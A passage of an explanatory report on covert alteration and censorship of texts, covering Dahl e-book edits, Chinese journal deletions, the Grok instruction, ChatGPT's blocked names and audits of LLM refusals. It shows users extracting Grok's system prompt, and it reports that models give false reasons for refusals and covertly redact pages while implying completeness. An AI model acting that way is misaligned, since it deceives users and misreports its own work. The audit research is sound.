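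Puffin Books, Penguin's children's imprint and Dahl's publisher, made the changes, and the new editions had already caused a loud public argument. E-book owners were surprised that the revisions also reached copies they had bought earlier. One of them, Clarissa Aykroyd, wrote that "Joseph Conrad was gone" from *Matilda* and that nobody had given her a choice about the update. *Kindle forced censored 'updates' of previously purchased books on readers*, published by the partisan outlet The Post Millennial, quotes her complaint, which agrees with the Times report.

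Penguin backed off the changes on 24 February after the backlash (Lawless, 2023, *Penguin backs off changes to Roald Dahl books*, Associated Press). The Times published its story about the e-books a day later. Dahl's publishers in the United States, France and the Netherlands declined to adopt the revisions.

Publishers revise old children's books fairly often, but a new printed edition doesn't change earlier copies. A family with a 1988 paperback of *Matilda* still had the mention of Conrad, while the edit changed the e-book Aykroyd already had. She noticed because she knew the book well, but a child reading it for the first time would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

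### Missing articles in Chinese law journals

Glenn Tiffert, a historian of Chinese law, found that 63 articles from 1956 to 1958 were missing from the digital editions of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the two dominant Chinese academic law journals of the 1950s (*Peering down the Memory Hole*, 2019). Hardly any reader could have noticed the omissions from the screen. Rebecca Tushnet's *Invisible Holes in History* (2020), a review for the legal site Jotwell, puts the missing material at more than 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages.

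The same 63 articles were missing from two databases: the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which has ties to Tsinghua University, and the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database. Both had carried them earlier, according to History News Network, and Tiffert was not sure when they disappeared. In an abstract reproduced in ayjay's blog post *two quotations on memory holes, present and future*, Tiffert blames the platforms for "stealthily redacting their holdings". The identical omissions suggest a common instruction but do not identify who gave it.

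Tiffert inferred the motive from what was missing. In the printed journals, lawyers debate judicial independence and the presumption of innocence until other writers abruptly begin denouncing those ideas and anyone who supports them. The databases removed most of one side of this exchange, so a historian who relied on them would find the attacks but few of the arguments they targeted.

The platforms also hid the gaps by leaving the missing articles out of their online tables of contents. An attentive reader could have noticed a jump in the page numbers on one platform, but the other showed no page numbers. The databases thus combined visibility control with content manipulation, because the shortened tables of contents were themselves altered texts.

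Tiffert discovered this by luck. Graeme Smith, a China researcher at the Australian National University, writes in an article for the Lowy Institute that Tiffert was about to throw away paper copies of the journals because the library paid for the digital ones, but on a hunch compared the two first. Few complete print runs exist outside China, and libraries often keep the fragile volumes in remote storage.

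Tiffert then checked other journals and found that *Studies in Law* had lost 87% of its pages for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system. Timothy Cheek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, found cuts within individual articles by the scholar Yu Jianrong, similar to the unannounced cuts in Chinese translations of foreign books. Tiffert also wrote an algorithm to identify articles a censor would dislike, with a reported success rate of 95%. A censor could therefore automate much of the selection even without a modern language model.

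Restoring the censored articles is harder than identifying which ones are missing. American copyright can protect the journals for 95 years from publication, so a Chinese rights holder could object if a foreign library posted the full set. Tushnet thinks fair use, the American rule allowing some copying without permission, would probably cover the censored articles, but expects legal uncertainty to deter libraries.

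In a more public case in 2017, Cambridge University Press blocked 315 articles and reviews in *The China Quarterly* for subscribers in China without consulting the journal's editors, but later reversed the decision. Unlike most of the 1950s authors, the journal's editors and authors were alive to object.

### A groom's new face in *Together*

The clearest recorded case of AI used to censor a finished work is the version of *Together* shown in mainland China in September 2025. In this Australian horror film, starring Dave Franco and Alison Brie, two people begin to fuse into one body. Brie's character learns from a wedding video that a man in their town has already fused with his husband. In the Chinese version, one of the two grooms had a woman's face.

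Hishow, the Chinese distributor, made the edit without permission, according to TheWrap's *Neon Pulls 'Together' From Chinese Theaters After Unauthorized Censorship*. Neon, which had sold Hishow the Chinese rights, said it did not approve of the edit. The coverage does not establish whether an official asked for the new face or Hishow made the change in advance to satisfy the censors. TheWrap described the alteration as AI-generated, while Bloomberg wrote in *China Film Edit Alters Gender of Gay Character Via Face Swap* (2025) that it "likely involved AI".

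People who saw the film on 12 September noticed the edit, and pictures of the two versions spread online, according to PinkNews' *Horror film Together pulled from Chinese cinemas* (2025). Bloomberg reported that many viewers learned of the edit only when they saw the comparisons. One person complained that the story now made less sense. On 24 September Neon demanded that Hishow stop distributing the altered version, and Hishow withdrew the film less than two weeks after its release.

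Earlier Chinese versions of foreign films had relied on cuts. *Bohemian Rhapsody* lost three minutes that touched on Freddie Mercury's sexuality and illness, and *Fantastic Beasts: The Secrets of Dumbledore* lost two lines about a past romance. Viewers may sense that something is missing after a clumsy cut. The face swap kept the scene at its original length and replaced a true detail with a false one.

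Most of this also applies to text, where the equivalent edit is much easier. Changing "his husband" to "his wife" takes one word, and a language model could then correct every later sentence in the novel that contradicts the change. Hishow's edit left the plot slightly broken, but a thorough rewrite of a book could avoid that.

The changes would probably be harder to detect too. A viewer can spot an altered face at a glance by comparing two stills, but a reader would have to go through two editions of a novel line by line. Neon could demand the film's withdrawal because it had sold Hishow the rights, but a novelist has no such contract with the maker of a browser that rewrites the novel on a reader's screen.

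### The instruction to Grok

In February 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI added a line to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Articles accusing either man of this stayed online unchanged, but an answer that followed the instruction would leave them out, and users would have no original answer to compare it with.

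Users found the line by asking Grok for its instructions. eWeek reported that one user asked, "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?" and told Grok to print all the instructions it followed in finding an answer. A chatbot can invent a plausible system prompt, so the printout alone would be weak evidence, but Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. This account of who ordered the change, if anyone did, rests on xAI's word.

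The instruction may not have worked very well. The Swedish site etn.se published a printout from 23 February in which Grok's draft reply names Elon Musk as the answer and then lists the rule about ignoring such sources. When Nolan tried similar questions, Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", but it isn't clear whether she asked before or after the reversal. Still, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described Grok as briefly blocked from naming either man, and Babuschkin did not dispute that the prompt had affected answers.

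Babuschkin argued that the episode was a success for openness, because xAI let users see its prompts. He has a point, since an operator who kept the prompt secret and trained the model not to repeat it would have been much harder to catch. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed the instructions again in July, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users accused it of leaning right. Arguments about Grok's politics continued, but anyone could read the new instructions and dispute them.

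### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it would begin an answer, erase it and show an error message. 404 Media found that the chat then ended, and that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards had the same result. Users soon found other names that triggered the error, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

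OpenAI had put a fixed filter around the model, as Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explained. The programmer Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. Developers who used the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names, so the names had not been removed from the models themselves. The company can add or remove such a filter in an afternoon, without retraining the model.

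The likely motive for the blocks was legal caution. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had been arrested for bribery, and Hood threatened to sue. Several of the others had also complained about false statements. The Deccan Herald quoted Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology and ethics, as saying that such legal trouble might explain the blocks. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and it removed that block. The other names still produced the error at the time of the Deccan Herald's report.

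Hood wanted a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood, so it would be unfair to call this reputation laundering. The filter was also very conspicuous. The sudden error drew far more attention to David Mayer than an ordinary answer would have, including five threads on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

Even so, the filter went largely unreported for a long time. Only people who typed one of a few names would see the error. According to *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, on the technology blog Techdirt, a reader had pointed out the block on Hood's name to the blog about a year and a half earlier, but the writer who meant to cover it never did.

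### Paid edits to Wikipedia

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had paid middlemen to alter clients' Wikipedia pages. The Bureau named Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a billion-dollar philanthropic project as beneficiaries. The middlemen did not disclose that they were being paid, which breaks Wikipedia's terms. The alleged edits ran from 2016 to 2024, according to *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, Briefly's summary of the Guardian's coverage. Portland has denied the allegations.

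The philanthropic project was AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates Foundation backs. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reported in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that editors had removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA's performance from its Wikipedia page. The investigation traced edits to 26 accounts controlled by one person. Wikipedia banned the network on suspicion of paid editing and reversed the changes to the AGRA page.

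Public relations firms were rewriting web content to improve clients' reputations long before generative AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger targeted campaigner on Wikipedia* (2011) exposed an account called Biggleswiki, run from another London firm, which edited pages about clients and their products. The account also deleted other users' warnings that an article was being changed for promotional purposes.

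In *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), published by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, the lab's researcher Alberto Fittarelli says small edits "punch above their weight" because people hardly notice them and a claim is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. Language models learn from Wikipedia and many chatbots search it, so a fact left out of one page may later be missing from answers that never mention the page.

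But edits are hard to hide on Wikipedia, because it keeps old versions of its pages and lets anyone compare them. In March 2026 a post on X, which Musk endorsed, cited the investigation as proof that Wikipedia was corrupt. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism replied in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that it had found nearly the opposite: people who break the rules struggle to make paid edits last. A firm trying to improve a client's record in a chatbot's answers would face no volunteer editors and no public page history.

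### How far the cases reach

Each case proves that a particular kind of alteration has happened at least once. None of them involves a censor using a language model to rewrite a stored text on its way to the reader. Hishow altered pictures, xAI changed an instruction, OpenAI blocked names, and people controlled the accounts that made the Wikipedia edits. Rewriting by a censor's language model may still be rare, or it may have gone undetected.

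Case reports can't show how common such alterations are, because they include only the ones somebody caught. Seven known cases would point to about 14 in total if outsiders notice half of all alterations, but about 700 if they notice one in a hundred. Systematic tests of chatbots can give better estimates for the questions they cover, because researchers choose those questions before they know the answers.

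Most of the content edits were discovered because someone had the original or remembered it. Aykroyd knew *Matilda* well, Tiffert had the paper journals, filmgoers had pictures from the foreign release, and Wikipedia's editors had the page history. Grok's answers, by contrast, had no original to compare them with, and users discovered the instruction behind them only because the chatbot displayed it.

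## Audits of AI services on banned and politically sensitive material

An audit is a systematic outside test of what a deployed service returns. Auditors count complete answers as well as faulty ones, so they can estimate how often a service refuses to answer or leaves something out. They usually can't tell why, because the company keeps its filters, instructions and training data private.

### What to compare an answer with

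Refusals are the easiest result to count because the user gets an error message or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". Other changes look like ordinary answers, so auditors can find them only by comparison.

| What the service does | What the user sees | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, an error message or a blank | The same request about a less sensitive subject |
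| Silent omission | An answer that seems complete | The original text, or a list of facts chosen beforehand |
| Substitution | An answer that seems complete but makes a different claim | The original text, plus evidence on whether the new claim is true |
| Softened wording | The same facts in vaguer or more cautious terms | Many answers about closely matched subjects |

A study by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds, compared chatbots' refusals across political targets. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would make a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one critical of Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A general rule against political pamphlets can't explain that difference. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*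 (Constantin, 2026) reported that refusals across leading models were twice as likely when the target was a repressive government.

Streisand and colleagues could find omissions by comparing translations published in China with the foreign originals. A chatbot's answer to an open question has no original, so auditors need a substitute. They can use the text a translator received, the reasoning a model wrote before answering, or a page they told the model to repeat.

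Softened wording calls for large numbers. A single cautious phrase proves nothing, since the same model may leave it out the next time.

Some ways of classifying AI answers don't detect omissions. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sort responses into complete refusals, partial refusals (which mix an objection with some help), answers without refusal, and irrelevant or nonsensical output. A fluent answer that left out the main fact would count as an answer without refusal. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their study to explicit refusals, leaving aside omission through selective framing.

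### Sentences that translators drop

*Lost in Translation*, the 2024 study of translation services available in China, covered Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. It found 11,634 censorship rules, according to a summary on Lantern, a site that catalogues research on censorship. A rule can be a single name or a combination of several components. When a text matches a rule, the service omits the matching sentence from the translation or returns no translation. Only Alibaba notifies the user, with the message "Query csi check not pass", which would mean little to most people.

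Accounts differ on whether Bing drops single sentences or the whole translation. The clearest evidence comes from Jeffrey Knockel, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, who told the news site Rest of World that "Bing always censors the entire output", so the user gets a blank (Chiu, 2024). He said that if two sentences in a five-paragraph text mention Xi Jinping, Bing's Chinese competitors delete those two and translate the rest.

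Lantern's summary lists 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and spellings in the Latin alphabet, that made Tencent withhold its whole translation too. Tencent therefore seems to remove single sentences for some triggers and the whole translation for others, while Bing removes the whole translation each time.

Returning a blank withholds more text than deleting a few sentences, but it lets users see that something is missing. Users will probably not notice two sentences missing from five paragraphs, because people use translators for languages they can't read well.

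Alibaba and Bing scan only the text that the user submits, while Baidu, Tencent and Youdao also scan the translation. Baidu and Tencent apply the same rules to both texts, and Youdao uses a separate set for each. Most of the rules are in Chinese, so a person translating an English news report into Chinese encounters less censorship on Alibaba or Bing than on the other three. The response to a match is most severe on Bing, but Bing is less likely to find one in that direction.

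Of 286 rules that the researchers sampled at random, only one concerned erotic content. The vast majority concerned dissidents, Communist Party leaders, the Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or criticism of the government, so the rules are unlikely to be a general filter for offensive material.

The total of 11,634 rules is a poor measure of strictness. Youdao alone accounted for 9,414 rules in the general test, and some of these repeat one Chinese character several times or string together nonsense that no person would write down. The researchers suspect that Youdao uses a machine-learning classifier alongside its keyword list. If so, many of its "rules" are test phrases that triggered the classifier. Tencent applied between 4% and 5% of its rules inconsistently, perhaps because its servers had different lists, so a user who tries again may get a different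 result.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an auditor can compare the reasoning with the answer to find what was left out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara made this comparison in February and March 2025 for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025).

They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves articles suppressed in China. For each topic they asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on "this social issue in China". As a baseline they used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and internet censorship in Iran.

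Only 12 of the 646 prompts (1.9%) produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. For the remaining topics, Qiu and colleagues calculated a relevance score:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning contained four words from the prompt's topic and the answer contained one of them, the score would be 25. In 72 of the 646 cases (11.1%), the score was zero because R1 had reasoned about the topic but used none of its words in the answer. Zero scores were more common for specific events than for general themes. Censorship rates were highest for legal institutions, politics and history, and zero for technology and the environment. Most of the affected prompts involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

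Many of these answers evaded the question rather than silently omitting information. Qiu and colleagues describe them as off-topic, and a user who asks about a protest will notice an answer about something else. The score also has a weakness, because an answer that refers to an event in other words can score zero.

The baseline is also small, at 20 ordinary topics. If 5% of ordinary topics produced a zero score, a sample of that size would still contain none about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Stronger evidence of a real difference comes from the full range of scores, which were lower for the sensitive topics. A gap at least that large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.029 for general themes and 0.001 for specific events.

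A second test looked for subtler changes.

1. Qiu and colleagues copied R1's complete reasoning for each topic.
2. They gave it as a prompt to DeepSeek-V3, the company's base model.
3. They treated V3's reply as the answer that R1 should have given and listed the words that appeared in one but not the other.

For specific events, R1's answers lacked the word "transparency" in 52 cases where V3 had used it, and "fact" or "evidence" in 58. R1 also tended to use "oversight" and "participation" less often. For general themes, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 on 49 topics and less often on 17. Qiu and colleagues see this as a trace of propaganda because "innovation" is among the 500 most frequent words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

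This evidence is weaker than the relevance scores. V3 comes from the same company as R1 and may avoid the same facts, which the comparison would then miss. V3 also received a long piece of analysis instead of a question, and could easily have picked up vocabulary from it. The words most often missing from R1's answers include "dimension", "core" and "objective", which suggests a difference in style at least as much as in politics. The *People's Daily* comparison also catches ordinary words such as "face" and "influence". The word lists cover only the sensitive topics, so they don't show how much the two models' vocabularies differ on harmless ones.

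Results can also depend on which version of a model auditors test. Naseh and colleagues found far more censorship of similar topics in smaller models derived from R1. Qiu and colleagues think those models may have had stricter moderation.

Unlike most chatbot users, R1 users can sometimes find what an answer leaves out by reading the model's reasoning, but only if the app displays it and they open it. DeepSeek also publishes R1's files, so another company can build the model into its own product and pass on the omissions without knowing about them.

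### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, supplied the original text that would otherwise be missing when checking a model's output. Their system, AI Watchman, sends a model the text of a Wikipedia page after the words "repeat after me:", so any response other than that text departs from the request.

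The collection contains 3,121 pages on 421 topics. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, supplied 401 of the topics, and the other 20 come from research on what Chinese censors remove. Dai and colleagues used the same version of each page in every test so that later edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results. They machine-translated the pages into Chinese for DeepSeek. In the summer of 2025 they repeated the test every two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's V3 chatbot, adding GPT-5 after its release in August. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels text as violent, sexual or otherwise harmful.

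| System | Refusals, all pages | Refusals, sensitive topics in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

*Explicit refusals in the AI Watchman audit, from Dai and colleagues.*

DeepSeek differed from its American competitors only in the second column, where it refused nearly a third of the pages. Its overall rate was similar to theirs, so an audit that mixed all subjects together would have missed the difference almost completely.

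Repeating the test revealed unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. Dai and colleagues mention the war in Gaza as a possible reason, but each topic has at most about ten pages, so the rise is roughly four refusals.

Dai and colleagues looked more closely at a second case, abortion. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. That week Texas legislators passed a bill targeting people who mail abortion drugs. GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose shortly afterwards. To rule out chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It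 refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test, so one query per page can mislead. The repeats make random variation an unlikely explanation for the rise, but they don't connect it with the Texas bill.

The stated reasons for refusals are not reliable evidence of their cause. Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, including its refusal to repeat the Wikipedia page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", but GPT-4.1 repeated longer pages more than 380 times. GPT-5's refusal to repeat "Weinstein effect", a page that lists people accused of sexual misconduct, cited possible defamation. Other refusals cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its text with attribution.

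Dai and colleagues found that models asked to repeat a page sometimes do not refuse, but substitute or redact passages, or give the false impression that they have repeated everything. They call this deceptive and describe it as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. When GPT-5 declined to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes and offered a neutral summary, the user knew that the summary was a replacement, but a user who receives a redacted page that appears complete has no warning that anything is missing.

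Dai and colleagues did not include these hidden changes in their refusal rates. Part of the fall from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 could be a shift from open refusals to hidden changes, but the rates don't show how much. In the repeated abortion test, GPT-4.1 openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times out of 100. It did not reproduce the page in the other 12 attempts either, and a count of open refusals can miss such failures.

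A passage missing from a model's copy isn't always suspicious, even when the auditor has the exact original. The median page in the collection has about 19,000 characters, and a model may skip lines because it is bad at copying long texts. An auditor would have to show that the missing passages were more sensitive than the ones the model kept. Few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopaedia, and a model that copies a page faithfully may still leave out facts when someone asks an ordinary question about the same subject.

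### Six models on challenged books

Books that people have tried to remove from American libraries are an obvious place to check whether AI companies have built book censorship into their models. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) tested six models on 200 such books, taken from the American Library Association's records of formal challenges between 2000 and 2023. They also tested the models on 200 books with no recorded challenge, matched by period and genre. They used 17 prompts for each book and collected 40,800 answers in total.

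The models refused 30 times, or in 0.07% of all tests. Of the 20,400 answers about challenged books, 27 (0.13%) were refusals. DeepSeek-V3 refused most often, at ten times. Answers about the two groups were nearly the same length.

The answers differed more in tone. On average, 44.6% of answers about challenged books contained a warning such as "mature content", compared with 33.3% of answers about other books. The gap ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hedging phrases such as "it depends on" were 1.9 to 4.8 points more frequent in answers about challenged books, with the largest gap in GPT-4o.

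How someone asked made a large difference:

| Request | Warning gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Explain for a library catalogue why the book has been challenged | +19.0 |
| Advise a parent whose 14-year-old wants to read it | +13.5 |
| Identify the main themes | +3.9 |
| Summarise the plot | +2.7 |
| Describe the most controversial or explicit scenes | −1.5 |

*How much more often warnings appeared for challenged books, averaged over six models.*

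The largest gap is also the easiest to explain without assuming the models are biased. The question presumes that somebody objected to the book, so an accurate answer about a challenged book has to mention the objection, while an answer about an unchallenged book has none to report. When the models summarised the plot, they treated the two groups almost equally. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the gaps for all 17 prompts average about 9.1 points while the overall gap is 11.2, even though every prompt contributed the same number of answers.

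Yu and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are. They estimate that about 65% of these books and 5% of the others contain sexual content. Writing *p* for the true share among challenged books and *q* for the share among the others, they model the rate at which answers mention it as

mention rate = (1 + γ)*p* − γ*q*

A γ of zero means the model reproduces the true share, and a positive γ means it exaggerates that share. GPT-4o's γ of 0.53 corresponds to a mention rate of about 97%, and Claude's γ of 0.22 to about 78%.

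The results for the unchallenged books do not fit this account very well. Across the six models, answers mentioned sexual content for 44.5% of these books, far more than 5%. A model that only exaggerated the contrast would hardly mention it for them. The real difference between the groups is about 60 points, while the difference in mentions is 43, so the models narrowed the contrast. A mention also does not necessarily mean the model claimed the content was there, because the software looked for keywords and could count a sentence reassuring a parent that a novel has no sex scenes.

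The results give little sign of a general effort to hide queer themes. Answers named LGBTQ+ themes in 24.6% of cases for challenged books and 1.0% for the others. About a quarter of the challenged books had drawn objections over such themes, so the rate is roughly what one would expect if the models usually mentioned them. Individual summaries may still have omitted them, and the average doesn't show whether a particular summary of *Two Boys Kissing* said that the book is about gay teenagers.

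The models almost never refused, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies have put these books off limits. When the Mason City school district used ChatGPT to choose books for removal, the chatbot discussed the books, and the district removed them. But Yu and colleagues measured what models say about books and did not compare any answer with a book's text. They also did not ask the models to shorten, translate or simplify a chapter, where an omission would be hardest to see. A company could also instruct its model to avoid certain themes, and an audit that reaches the models directly through their programming interfaces would miss that instruction.

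The test also applies to American controversies. Yu and colleagues found similar results for Chinese and Western models and conclude that national regulation does not drive the differences in treatment. That may be true for *Gender Queer*, which does not particularly concern the Chinese government. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 0.29% of questions about the challenged books, but Dai and colleagues found that the same company's chatbot refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China.

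### Models that learned from censored text

Gaps in a model's training text can lead to censored answers even without a filter or instruction. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) proposes testing this with the two forms of written Chinese. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A question can be nearly identical in both, but much more of the Simplified text on the web has passed through mainland censorship. Ahmed and Knockel would give a model the same prompts in each script and measure how closely its answers resemble known censored content.

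Their exploratory tests suggested that answers in Simplified Chinese largely followed the Chinese government's information controls, unlike answers in Traditional Chinese. They suspect that models unintentionally spread censorship to Chinese speakers abroad. Their short proposal reported only first results, but the two researchers pursued the question with Greenstadt in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, the 2025 paper that found signs of such bias in every popular model it tested.

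Comparing answers in Simplified and Traditional Chinese keeps the model, company and question the same. A rule that applies to a subject in every language would affect both answers equally, so a difference suggests that the training text is responsible. This isn't conclusive, because a company could filter Simplified Chinese more strictly, and safety training may work better in one script than in the other. Texts from Taiwan also have their own political slant, so Traditional Chinese isn't a neutral baseline.

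Censored translations show how such gaps could persist. If a model's training data include a foreign novel only in its mainland edition, they lack the paragraphs that the publisher removed, possibly years before the model was trained. The model can then omit a scene from a summary without filtering out anything it learned.

### State orders, safety training, skewed data and mistakes

The same missing fact can therefore have very different causes, and the audits favour different explanations for different services.

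State pressure best explains the blocking by Chinese translation services and DeepSeek's refusals. Dai and colleagues note that Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and the blocked subjects are largely those that Chinese censors remove elsewhere. DeepSeek's refusals were also consistent. Over the whole monitoring period, it switched between refusing and answering on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. A fixed rule would produce this consistency, and "Content Exists Risk" is an error from DeepSeek's servers, which suggests a filter outside the model.

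The law alone does not determine how much a company censors. Bing operates in China under the same government as its competitors, yet it blanks a whole text where they may delete two sentences. Some of that severity must be Microsoft's own choice, either out of caution or because a filter that blocks whole texts is easier to build.

Safety training accounts for some results that look political. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged China-related topics more often than any other category, but violence was the reason for 81.5% of all its flags. It also flagged a page on human rights abuses in Turkmenistan and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A filter that reacts to descriptions of violence will block many accounts of repression, whoever committed it. The filter's developers may have had no view on China, but readers still lose information about the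 abuses.

Yadav and colleagues tried to distinguish refusals made for safety from political censorship. They built 3,600 prompts, half from tweets that had been removed or withheld in five countries and half from questions sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then replaced each prompt with a mild question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. The researchers argue that a model that refuses this question is censoring the subject, because the question contains nothing harmful. By that standard, most of the seven models they tested censored to some extent.

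Yadav and colleagues also measure the share of refusals that disappear with milder prompts, using *S* = 1 − *R*c/*R*r, where *R*r is the refusal rate for the original prompts and *R*c the rate for the mild ones. If a model refused 40% of the originals and 10% of the mild versions, *S* would be 0.75. The meaning of *S* is unclear. The researchers count remaining refusals, such as the 10% in this example, as censorship, but elsewhere they treat the drop itself as a sign of censorship, reasoning that political content must have caused the extra refusals. The mild versions remove hostile or inflammatory wording along with the political intent, so either could explain the drop.

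Skewed training data explains one-sided answers better than it explains refusals. A model trained on little text about an event will give a thin or slanted account, but that lack of text wouldn't make it return an error message. DeepSeek's nearly equal refusal rates in English and Chinese also suggest that censored Chinese text isn't the main cause of its refusals. The cause of the missing words in the R1 audit is less clear, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether it is the training text, later training to follow company policy, or a filter applied at the end.

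Error probably explains much of GPT-4.1's behaviour. It refused some pages for their length but repeated longer ones, and it changed its response to the same page between rounds. Such errors can still affect some topics more than others. If a model tends to refuse text that is both long and grim, it will refuse pages on persecution more often than pages on gardening.

Because R1's files are public, researchers could narrow down the causes of its refusals by running the model on their own computers, where the company's external filters have no effect. Any refusal that disappeared would have come from those filters, and any that remained would have come from the model's training. The test would still not show whether an official demanded that training, a manager anticipated the demand, or nobody considered the subject. With Grok, the public learned from an xAI cofounder that someone had deliberately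 written the instruction about Musk and Trump.

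## Tests of altered product reviews and recommendations

Online shops often show an AI summary directly above the reviews it condenses, so shoppers can check it far more easily than chatbot users can check an answer about politics. But few shoppers are likely to check, and a seller can profit when they don't.

Suppose a kettle has 200 reviews averaging 4.1 stars, and 30 of them report overheating. Someone could hide the complaint by removing those 30 reviews. If they averaged two stars, the total would fall to 170 and the rating would rise to about 4.5. The change might attract attention, and the 30 customers could discover that their reviews were gone. Someone could instead rewrite one sentence of the review summary. All 200 reviews and the 4.1-star rating would stay in place, but anyone who read only the summary, probably most shoppers, would not see the complaint.

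| Act | What happens to the kettle's page | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing reviews | 400 fake five-star reviews cut the share reporting overheating from 15% to 5% | Anyone who spots the burst of praise |
| Suppressing reviews | The 30 complaints disappear or move to the last page | The 30 customers |
| Changing the wording of reviews | "Overheats" becomes "gets quite warm" | The 30 customers, if they reread their reviews |
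| Changing the summary | The summary praises the kettle's speed and omits the overheating | Anyone who compares it with the reviews |

Suppressing reviews is visibility control, while changing their wording or their summary is content manipulation. Adding fake reviews leaves the genuine ones intact but makes them a smaller share of what shoppers and models read.

A company can alter a summary more safely than a review because no customer wrote the summary and nobody outside the company knows what it should say. Summaries can also greatly affect sales. In an experiment with 70 people described in MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, 84% would buy a product after reading AI summaries, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews.

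### Review summaries on Amazon and TripAdvisor

Amazon has shown a review summary similar to the kettle's, though apparently by accident. It introduced AI review summaries in August 2023, and Bloomberg checked dozens of them for a report carried by The Star as *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023). The summary for a backpack with 21,315 ratings didn't mention its straps, although more than 900 customers had complained that they were cheap. The summary for a pack of mason jars mentioned rusting lids, which only 16 customers had reported among more than 3,000 ratings.

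Amazon thus left out a complaint equal to about 4% of one product's ratings and highlighted one equal to about 0.5% of another's. Error is the more likely explanation, because a shop trying to hide bad news would probably not have highlighted the complaint about rust. Sellers mostly objected to exaggerated criticism, and Lesley Hensell, who advises them, wanted an effective way to dispute a summary. Amazon said it had heard very few concerns and would keep improving the feature.

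A later audit, Zhai and Ching's *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (2026), collected data on 16,921 Amazon products and found a more systematic problem. It explains Amazon's summaries using the company's own descriptions.

1. Software looks for themes that many reviews mention, such as "battery life".
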